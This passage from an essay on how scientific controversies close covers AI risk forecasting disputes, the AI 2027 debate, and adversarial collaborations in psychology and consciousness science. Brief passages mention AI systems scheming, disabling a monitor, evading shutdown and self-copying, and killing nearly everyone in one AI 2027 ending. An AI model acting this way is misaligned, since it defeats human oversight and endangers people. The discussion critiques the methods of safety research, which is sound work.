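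Each group could easily explain the other's estimate without addressing the arguments for it. People who already fear that AI will kill everyone are more likely to spend years studying the danger, so the experts may have been unusually worried before they became experts. Superforecasters earned their reputations on questions that resolve within a year or two, where expecting little change usually works well. Both explanations are plausible, but they describe reasons for holding a view that are unrelated to whether it is correct. Neither is a charge of ideology, since neither mentions politics or loyalty. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director went through the specific disagreements behind the gap, which is more useful than choosing between the two explanations.

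The institute also examined forecasts on the questions with short deadlines. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that 38 of the 172 questions, on subjects such as renewable energy, bioweapons and AI benchmarks, now have known answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had performed about equally well overall, so the results gave people little reason to trust one group more than the other on the long-term questions.

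According to Longterm Wiki, experts had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent to the AI progress that later occurred, while superforecasters had given it 9.7 per cent. This is evidence that the superforecasters, who were the more sceptical group, underestimated how fast AI would improve. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because an average taken only over things that happened favours anyone who expected a lot to happen, even without good reason. Someone can also correctly predict rapid progress and be wrong about whether AI will kill people.

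Humanity's survival since 2022 is almost no evidence for either group's estimate over the other's, because both made it very likely. If each estimate is spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the experts' figure implies a chance of about 99.9 per cent that AI would not cause extinction in the first three years, and the superforecasters' figure implies about 99.99 per cent. A dispute like this will stay open for a long time unless the two sides can find earlier events about which their predictions differ.

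### AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

In April 2025, two texts brought a sharper form of this disagreement to the public. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, was a month-by-month story in which a company builds AI systems in early 2027 that program better than any human. These systems speed up AI research, and superintelligent systems exist by the end of that year. In one of the two endings, they kill nearly everyone. *AI as Normal Technology*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, compared AI to electricity. They argued that businesses and institutions usually take decades to reorganize around a new capability.

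The most detailed criticism of *AI 2027* was about mathematics. Its timeline model used the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In one version, each doubling of that length takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. A physicist who writes under the name titotal pointed out that this assumption nearly fixes the date by itself. If the first doubling takes time *T*, then *n* doublings take

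10 × *T* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

so even an infinite number of doublings takes only ten times as long as the first. Suppose *T* is four and a half months. A system that needs ten more doublings to reach the target gets there in about 29 months. One that starts a thousand times further back needs 20 doublings but arrives only ten months later. At a steady pace of four and a half months per doubling, the second system would need 45 months more than the first.

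Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, replied publicly and accepted some corrections. He defended the idea that the doublings would speed up, because a system that could do everything people can do would have no limit on the length of its tasks, and a steady exponential trend never reaches that point. His argument supports some acceleration, but not the specific figure of 10 per cent or the assumption that it applies already, and the exchange showed readers that these were the points to doubt.

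Alexander and his colleagues gave a similar answer to Narayanan and Kapoor in an essay whose title described AI as a "profoundly abnormal technology". They pointed out that people had quickly begun using chatbots at work, often before their employers had reorganized anything. The Princeton researchers could reply that using a tool is different from redesigning a hospital around it, and that economic data will eventually show which matters more.

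Narayanan and Kapoor called the expectation of superintelligence a worldview, with its own assumptions, vocabulary and ways of reading evidence. That sounds like Mannheim's total conception of ideology. But they also called their own position a worldview, as Mannheim would have advised, so this is not a case of each side calling only the other ideological. Some writers from both sides later published a joint statement.

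When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him his shares. His refusal does not make his forecast accurate, but it is hard to reconcile with some critics' claim that such scenarios are advertising for AI companies.

### Scheming machines and signing apes

In a dispute over experiments, critics came closer to questioning whether a line of research was scientific. Some safety researchers test whether AI systems "scheme", or secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, compared this work with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes.

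The ape studies had begun with exciting anecdotes. A chimpanzee called Washoe reportedly signed "water" and "bird" when she saw a swan. The psychologist Herbert Terrace raised another chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and at first believed that Nim was forming sentences. When he studied the videotapes, he found that Nim was mostly imitating his teachers or responding to their prompts. Terrace published this in 1979, and much of the enthusiasm and funding disappeared.

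Summerfield and colleagues thought research on scheming risked the same mistakes. They wrote that researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes, described models in human terms such as "wanting" or "pretending", often ran experiments without control conditions, and had no clear theory of what scheming is. For example, if a prompt tells a model to reach its goal no matter what, an experimenter needs to know how the model behaves without that instruction before concluding that it has dangerous goals of its own.

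They also suggested why researchers might make these mistakes. They observed that much of the work came from a small, close-knit group of overlapping authors who expected superintelligence soon, and whose sincere worry might lead them to read too much into ambiguous behaviour. This criticism attributes bias to group membership, so it is at least a mild ideology charge. It differs from a denial of legitimacy because the critics wanted the research to continue and said how to improve it. Researchers can answer the criticism by adding a control condition, without having to prove that their group holds varied opinions.

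AI safety researchers also made this criticism. If safety researchers accuse each other of groupthink, the same accusation from an outsider is weaker evidence of hostility between camps, because both critics may be reacting to the same weak experiments.

Defenders of the research reply that a program that disables a monitor does the same damage whether or not it "wants" to, so engineers need to know when this happens even if they have no theory of machine intentions. The comparison with apes is also limited, because chimpanzees were no better at language in 1979 than in 1970, whereas developers keep releasing more capable models. A fair test that finds nothing in one model may find something in the next. Experiments still need control conditions even if both arguments are right.

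### Commercial fear and denial

Claims about opponents' motives are easier to find in short public remarks. In October 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng told an Australian newspaper that some large technology companies were creating fear of human extinction because they did not want to compete with freely available AI models. He warned that frightened politicians might pass laws that would burden those competitors. Geoffrey Hinton answered on social media that he had left Google to speak freely about the threat, which did not fit Ng's explanation.

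Hinton's reply answered the claim that commercial interest explains the fear in general. Ng's claim was closer to saying that some companies were exploiting a fear that other people sincerely held, and the reply did not settle whether that was true. Ng had a financial interest of his own, since he ran a fund that invested in new AI companies. Neither man's finances are evidence about whether a powerful system would obey its developers.

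People who warn of catastrophe have also attributed their critics' views to motives. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell grouped several common objections under the heading "Denial", including the claims that superintelligent machines are impossible and that it is too soon to worry. The word suggests that his colleagues could not face an unwelcome truth. But Russell stated each objection and gave reasons against it, which readers can judge apart from the heading. He also complained of tribalism, in which people treat any mention of risk as an attack on AI research.

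By 2026 some of the participants had more results to argue about. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in May and the technology writer Ramez Naam in September used mostly data to dispute claims that AI progress was accelerating. The AI Futures Project graded its own earlier predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose tournament had found a large gap between experts and superforecasters, said that the median expert on its newer panel seemed to be underestimating progress. When an organization publishes its own panel's likely errors, critics can discuss those errors instead of its motives.

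By Merton's test, speculation about motive seldom replaced argument in the longer works. Dreyfus, Papert, Lighthill, and Summerfield and colleagues all speculated about their opponents' psychology, but each also raised objections that didn't depend on it. McCarthy, titotal and Lifland hardly speculated at all. However, these are prominent works with ample space for argument. Nobody has counted how often motive replaces argument in a representative sample of what researchers say about AI forecasts. Ng's exchange with Hinton suggests that this happens more often in interviews and posts than in papers.

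## Procedures meant to settle disputes between rival camps

Losing his bet on computer chess settled one question for John McCarthy but didn't change his other beliefs about machines. Long disputes usually end in other ways, if they end at all. The bioethicists H. Tristram Engelhardt and Arthur Caplan edited a volume on the subject, *Scientific Controversies*. Its chapter *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987) distinguishes five kinds of closure, using the word to mean only that a controversy has ended, which can happen without anyone finding the truth.

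1. In closure by sound argument, one side shows that it is right, and the others accept its view for that reason.
2. In closure by consensus, nearly everyone comes to agree, whether or not the shared view is correct.
3. In closure by procedure, a court, committee or vote decides the matter.
4. In closure by negotiation, the parties accept a compromise that neither thinks ideal.
5. In closure by loss of interest, people drop the subject.

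Consensus doesn't require the losing side to agree. Joseph Weber, for example, never gave up his claim to have detected gravitational waves. Negotiation is harder for camps that deny each other's legitimacy, because each has to accept the other as worth negotiating with. It is also an odd way to establish a fact, since two biochemists who count two and four protons should not compromise on three. They can, however, negotiate about which experiment would show who is right.

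### Agreeing on a test in advance

Psychologists call a study that rivals design together an adversarial collaboration. It usually has four steps.

1. Each side writes down what its theory predicts, and together they look for a question on which the predictions differ.
2. They design the study jointly and agree which results would count against which theory.
3. A neutral arbiter whom both sides trust runs or supervises the study.
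4. They publish the results whatever they turn out to be, and each side may add its own interpretation.

The second step matters because people look harder for faults in results they dislike. Brandt objected to Adler's comparison province only after he had seen her answer. If they had chosen the provinces together, he would have had to raise any objection before he knew whose side it would help.

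An early success involved a dispute between the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez. Erez had found that people perform better when they help to set their own goals, while Latham had found that goals assigned by a supervisor work just as well. Edwin Locke, a colleague of both, acted as mediator, and the three designed four experiments together. They reported in 1988 that the earlier results had differed mainly because of the instructions. Erez had assigned goals in a few curt words, whereas Latham had given reasons for them and encouraged people to accept them. Both accepted this explanation and could now believe the other's data.

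Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Daniel Kahneman had less success settling a dispute in 2001. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had described a woman called Linda to people, many of whom then judged it more likely that she was a bank teller and a feminist than that she was a bank teller. This is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig thought the word "and" misled people, and that the error would disappear if the question asked how many women out of a hundred fitted each description. In three experiments arbitrated by Mellers, asking about numbers of women did not remove the error by itself, but the error disappeared with Hertwig's clearer wordings once the experimenters left out some unrelated items. Kahneman and Hertwig accepted these results but published different interpretations of them.

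### A joint test of two theories of consciousness

A much larger collaboration began in 2018, when a small group of researchers met in Seattle to plan a test of two theories of consciousness. According to global neuronal workspace theory, developed by the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, is central to this broadcast. The psychiatrist Giulio Tononi, who first proposed integrated information theory, started from features he thinks every experience has, such as unity, and inferred what a physical system must be like to have experiences. The theory measures consciousness by a quantity called Φ (phi), which is higher the more a system's parts act on one another as a unified whole. Its supporters expect the part of the human brain with the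 highest Φ to lie mostly towards the back of the cortex.

Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published the plan in *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* four months before the consortium announced its main findings. Dehaene, Tononi and Christof Koch, another prominent supporter of integrated information theory, co-wrote the paper. In the experiment, 256 participants watched for particular targets among pictures of faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes. Each picture appeared for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. The researchers recorded brain activity with two kinds of scanner and, in 34 epilepsy patients, with electrodes inside the skull.

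Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025) published the final results in *Nature* as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Workspace theory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the brain represent what a person sees? | Mainly at the back of the cortex | In the prefrontal cortex as well | Activity in both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back clearly distinguished which way a face was turned |
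| What happens while a picture stays on the screen? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture | The prefrontal cortex responds briefly when the picture appears and again when it vanishes | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back followed the picture's duration; in the main analysis, none of 655 prefrontal electrodes showed both responses |
| Which areas become synchronized? | Visual areas at the back, for as long as the experience lasts | Visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly | The agreed measure supported neither theory; a further, exploratory measure found brief links, which fitted the workspace theory better |

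By the criteria both sides had approved, the most serious failure for integrated information theory was the lack of lasting synchrony at the back of the cortex, and for the workspace theory it was the lack of a response when the picture vanished. The criteria were lenient, since a theory could pass a prediction if just one of the tested features behaved as expected. Integrated information theory passed on duration, for example, although the brain's information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second.

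Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner and printed separate comments from the two camps. They write that they kept supporters of the theories from collecting or analysing the data. The Cogitate Consortium's web page about the project does list Melanie Boly both as a proponent of integrated information theory and as head of one of the hospital sites, but other people collected and analysed the data from that site.

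### From a theatre in New York to an open letter

After showing early results at a conference in Amsterdam, the consortium presented its main findings on 23 June 2023 to an audience of more than 600 in a New York theatre. Snaprud's *Scientists Portrayed as Mass Murderers* describes how the evening began with the settling of a bet. In 1998 Koch had bet the philosopher David Chalmers a case of wine that within 25 years someone would find a simple brain process that always accompanies a conscious experience. Both men had forgotten the exact terms, but Snaprud had recorded Chalmers explaining them the morning after the bet was made. Chalmers was declared the winner. Mudrik then showed the new results on a screen, with successful predictions in green boxes and failed ones in red, and integrated information theory had the most green.

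Bayne (2023) called the results inconclusive, since some favoured one theory and some the other. But some journalists wrote of winners and losers, or described integrated information theory as "leading" or "dominant". This angered the neuroscientist Megan Peters, who pointed out that there were dozens of other theories. She also objected to presenting results to journalists before independent researchers had reviewed them.

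Peters's former mentor Hakwan Lau, who has a theory of his own, reviewed the paper for *Nature* that July. According to Zimmer (2025), Lau judged that the consortium had not specified carefully enough where in the brain it would test each prediction. In September, Lau, Peters and others published an open letter, signed by 124 people, that called integrated information theory pseudoscience.

Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023) quotes the signers' main argument, that if the theory is right, very simple systems, and on some readings even plants, may be conscious. The signers considered such claims untestable and said the experiment had tested only "hand-picked auxiliary components" that many other theories share. Until someone could test the theory as a whole, they wrote, "the pseudoscience label should indeed apply". They allowed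 that the theory might have intellectual merit, but said they had a duty to protect the public from misinformation.

This was a full denial of legitimacy, and it surprised people. Horgan writes in *The Brouhaha Over Consciousness and "Pseudoscience"* that some members of the two camps had known each other for decades and usually criticized each other genially. A critic of the theory reported in Nautilus that nearly half the respondents to a survey at the field's main conference had called the theory definitely or probably promising.

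Some objections came from people who did not accept the theory. Chalmers compared the word "pseudoscience" to "dropping a nuclear bomb over a regional dispute". Erik Hoel, a former doctoral student of Tononi's, had published papers on the theory's problems but defended it in *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He did not think a large panel of experts should decide such questions by declaring an idea misinformation.

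### The exchange in *Nature Neuroscience*

The critics, about a hundred in all, gave their reasons at greater length in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?* (Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues, 2025). They mainly argued that nobody can test the theory's central claims, even in principle. To calculate Φ for a brain, one would have to consider how every component, at every scale of space and time, constrains the brain's past and future states. Researchers can calculate it exactly only for tiny idealized systems, such as small grids of logic gates. The theory implies that some of these grids are conscious even when inactive, which the critics thought was no different from saying that the grids have souls.

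A theory can be scientific even if its calculations are too long for any computer. Chemists cannot solve their equations exactly for large molecules either, so they test approximations. The critics have a better argument about the evidence from approximations. Studies inspired by the theory have found that brain activity is less complex in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in waking people, but almost any sensible measure of complexity would show this and many theories predict it, so the finding gives no particular support to Φ. The argument about inactive grids is harder to assess, because nobody can confirm that a grid is unconscious by examining it. Any theory that gives an answer for such systems goes beyond what people can observe.

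Klincewicz and colleagues also cited proponents' ambition to explain free will and the nature of existence with the theory, and its promotion in the media. These are weaker grounds, and they conceded that misrepresenting a theory does not make it unscientific. To their credit, they said the theory would be scientific if it had a practical measure derived directly from its mathematics. They also worried that an untestable theory could influence decisions about abortion, unresponsive patients and the welfare of animals and AI systems. This concern is a good reason to ask for strong evidence before using the theory in a hospital.

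Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?* that their theory accounts for experience in testable terms and has decades of mathematical and empirical work behind it. They added that attempts to call it pseudoscientific "expose a crisis in the dominant computational-functionalist paradigm", which explains the mind through the brain's computations. Zimmer quotes their remark that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact".

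Each side also attributed the other's position to something besides evidence. Lau told Snaprud that private foundations had paid for much of the field's research because public agencies were reluctant to, so success depended on media attention and personal connections with billionaires. He thought this directed money to bad science, integrated information theory in particular. Koch is the chief scientist of one of these foundations, and another paid for the experiment. Tononi told Snaprud only that "some people accuse others of their own sins". Neither explanation involves politics, so both are closer to the biochemists' remarks about careers than to the charges in the sociobiology dispute.

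In *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, published in the same journal, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) critically assessed the accusation and looked for what the field could learn from the clash.

### Why the joint test did not prevent the letter

The letter came from people who had not agreed to the test. Dehaene, whose theory was the official rival, did not join the critics, and the *Nature* paper shares no authors with the critics' 2025 article. An adversarial collaboration commits only its participants to accepting the test as fair. Supporters of other theories had no say in the predictions and could reasonably feel that the consortium had chosen the two leading theories without them.

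The experiment also could not answer the letter's main complaint. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical or computational core of either theory is difficult to test directly, so they tested each theory's predictions about particular brain areas. They add that a theorist who gets bad results could choose different areas and keep the core. Even if integrated information theory had passed every test, someone who thought its core untestable would still have thought so. The workspace theory has the same problem, although its supporters don't use it to say which inanimate objects are conscious.

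Finally, the event itself made the critics angrier. They thought scientists had just given a public endorsement, with a scoreboard, to a theory that had no claim to be scientific. Chalmers, one of the organizers, later told Snaprud that it might have been better to release the results more quietly. A quieter release might have delayed the letter, but Lau said the problem had been building for a decade.

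There is little sign that the experiment changed the minds of the theories' leaders. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 paper on measurement in consciousness research, reports that supporters of the workspace theory have published their own reading of the data. Lau told Zimmer that the results did not seem to have affected the theories. Anil Seth, who was not part of the consortium, thought the most one could hope for was that "other people may change their minds", but nobody seems to have measured whether they did.

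The two camps that took part kept working together. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in monkeys and mice. Tononi and Koch co-wrote it with Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the workspace theory. Some people also cooperated despite the dispute over the letter. Axel Cleeremans, who contributed to the critics' 2025 article, wrote a long survey of the field, *Consciousness science*, with Mudrik and Seth that same year.

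The letter did some damage outside these groups. A few weeks after it appeared, a neurobiologist examining one of Mudrik's doctoral students began by asking why they were talking about consciousness at all, since "we've just heard that it's pseudoscience". When Mudrik and Lau met in Tokyo in 2024, their conversation was respectful but not cordial. She told him his words had affected many people, and he replied that young researchers needed to know what they were getting into and that he was leaving the field.

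### Forecasters and experts on AI risk

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute followed up its forecasting tournament with an adversarial collaboration on a question that no experiment can answer. Its 2024 report, *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, describes 22 participants who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse almost as bad. The "concerned" group consisted of experts in relevant fields, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Both groups read background material and argued with each other with the help of moderators. The median sceptic spent about 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant about 31.

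The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 per cent, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1 to 0.12 per cent. The gap narrowed almost entirely because the concerned group moved, and that group's final estimate was still more than 160 times the sceptics'.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that resolving one of the top cruxes could be expected to close about 5 per cent of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20.

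An invented example shows why even a good question may do so little to narrow a disagreement. Suppose a concerned expert puts the risk at 20 per cent and the chance of a yes answer at 60 per cent. She would move to 22 per cent after a yes and 17 after a no. A sceptic puts the risk at about 0.1 per cent and the chance of a yes at 10 per cent. He would move to 0.6 per cent after a yes and 0.04 after a no. A yes would widen the gap to 21.4 points, because she would become more worried too, and a no would narrow it to 17. If the true chance of a yes is 35 per cent, halfway between their estimates, the gap would average 18.5 points afterwards, compared with 19.9 before, so nearly all of the disagreement would remain even though both had learned something.

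The groups were much closer on the broader question of how likely AI was to have severe negative effects on humanity within the next thousand years, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being. The median estimate was 40 per cent in the concerned group and 30 per cent among the sceptics. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon things could go badly wrong and in what way. Someone who saw only the estimates for 2100 might have concluded that the sceptics thought AI was harmless.

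Matthews, a journalist who reported on the study, concluded that the disagreement did not come from a lack of information or exposure to other views, because the participants had received plenty of both and barely changed their minds. This is a reasonable conclusion about these 22 people, whom the institute had recruited because they disagreed. It leaves open whether they distrusted each other's evidence or interpreted it differently. The original report's subtitle referred to the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration. The subtitle of the journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg et al., 2025), mentioned only its "limits".

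The collaboration barely changed beliefs, and the published figures do not measure respect. But each group named evidence that would move it towards the other's view. The AI companies and their critics had not done this in their short public remarks about motives.

### A statement of common ground

The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, and Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, tried a less formal approach. Members of the two groups have debated each other at least three times. Narayanan and Kapoor have also explained in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views and why people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another. The AI Futures Project's *AI as profoundly abnormal technology* disputes six of Narayanan and Kapoor's claims but thanks them for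 the effort they put into the debates.

On 12 November 2025, five members of the two groups published a joint article, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). They looked for claims that both sides could accept without giving up their forecasts, and did not compromise on a date for superintelligence. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until someone built "strong AGI", a system that could match people at nearly everything. Such a system, they agreed, would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet, even if it still failed at some mundane tasks at the end of the decade.

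They also agreed on several policies. They wrote that AI systems should not control critical infrastructure or make important decisions on their own, because nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. They supported transparency from developers, independent audits, and governments with enough expertise to follow what companies are doing. They thought it was generally good for businesses to adopt AI, but that it would be bad if a company secretly used AI to rapidly improve AI.

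This is closure by negotiation on some policy questions, while the dispute about the future stays open. Some of the agreement came easily, because both sides can accept a claim about what happens before strong AGI and still disagree about when strong AGI will arrive. The agreement on policies was more substantial, because a government that does not know which forecast is right could adopt the audits now, with support from both groups.

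The article is also a good example of what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call critical bridging, since its authors stated their disagreements and still worked together. It probably reflected existing respect between them more than it created new respect, because people who thought their rivals were frauds would not have debated them three times and then written an article with them. It may have done more for readers by showing that they could accept one forecast without despising people who held the other, though nobody has tested this.

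Outsiders can also propose such agreements. In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026), five analysts writing for the research organization RAND, proposed a shared starting point for polarized debates about advanced AI. They argued that people would benefit from AI only if they kept meaningful control over their lives and competing powers remained reasonably stable. Unlike Kapoor and Kokotajlo, however, outsiders cannot commit either camp to what they propose.
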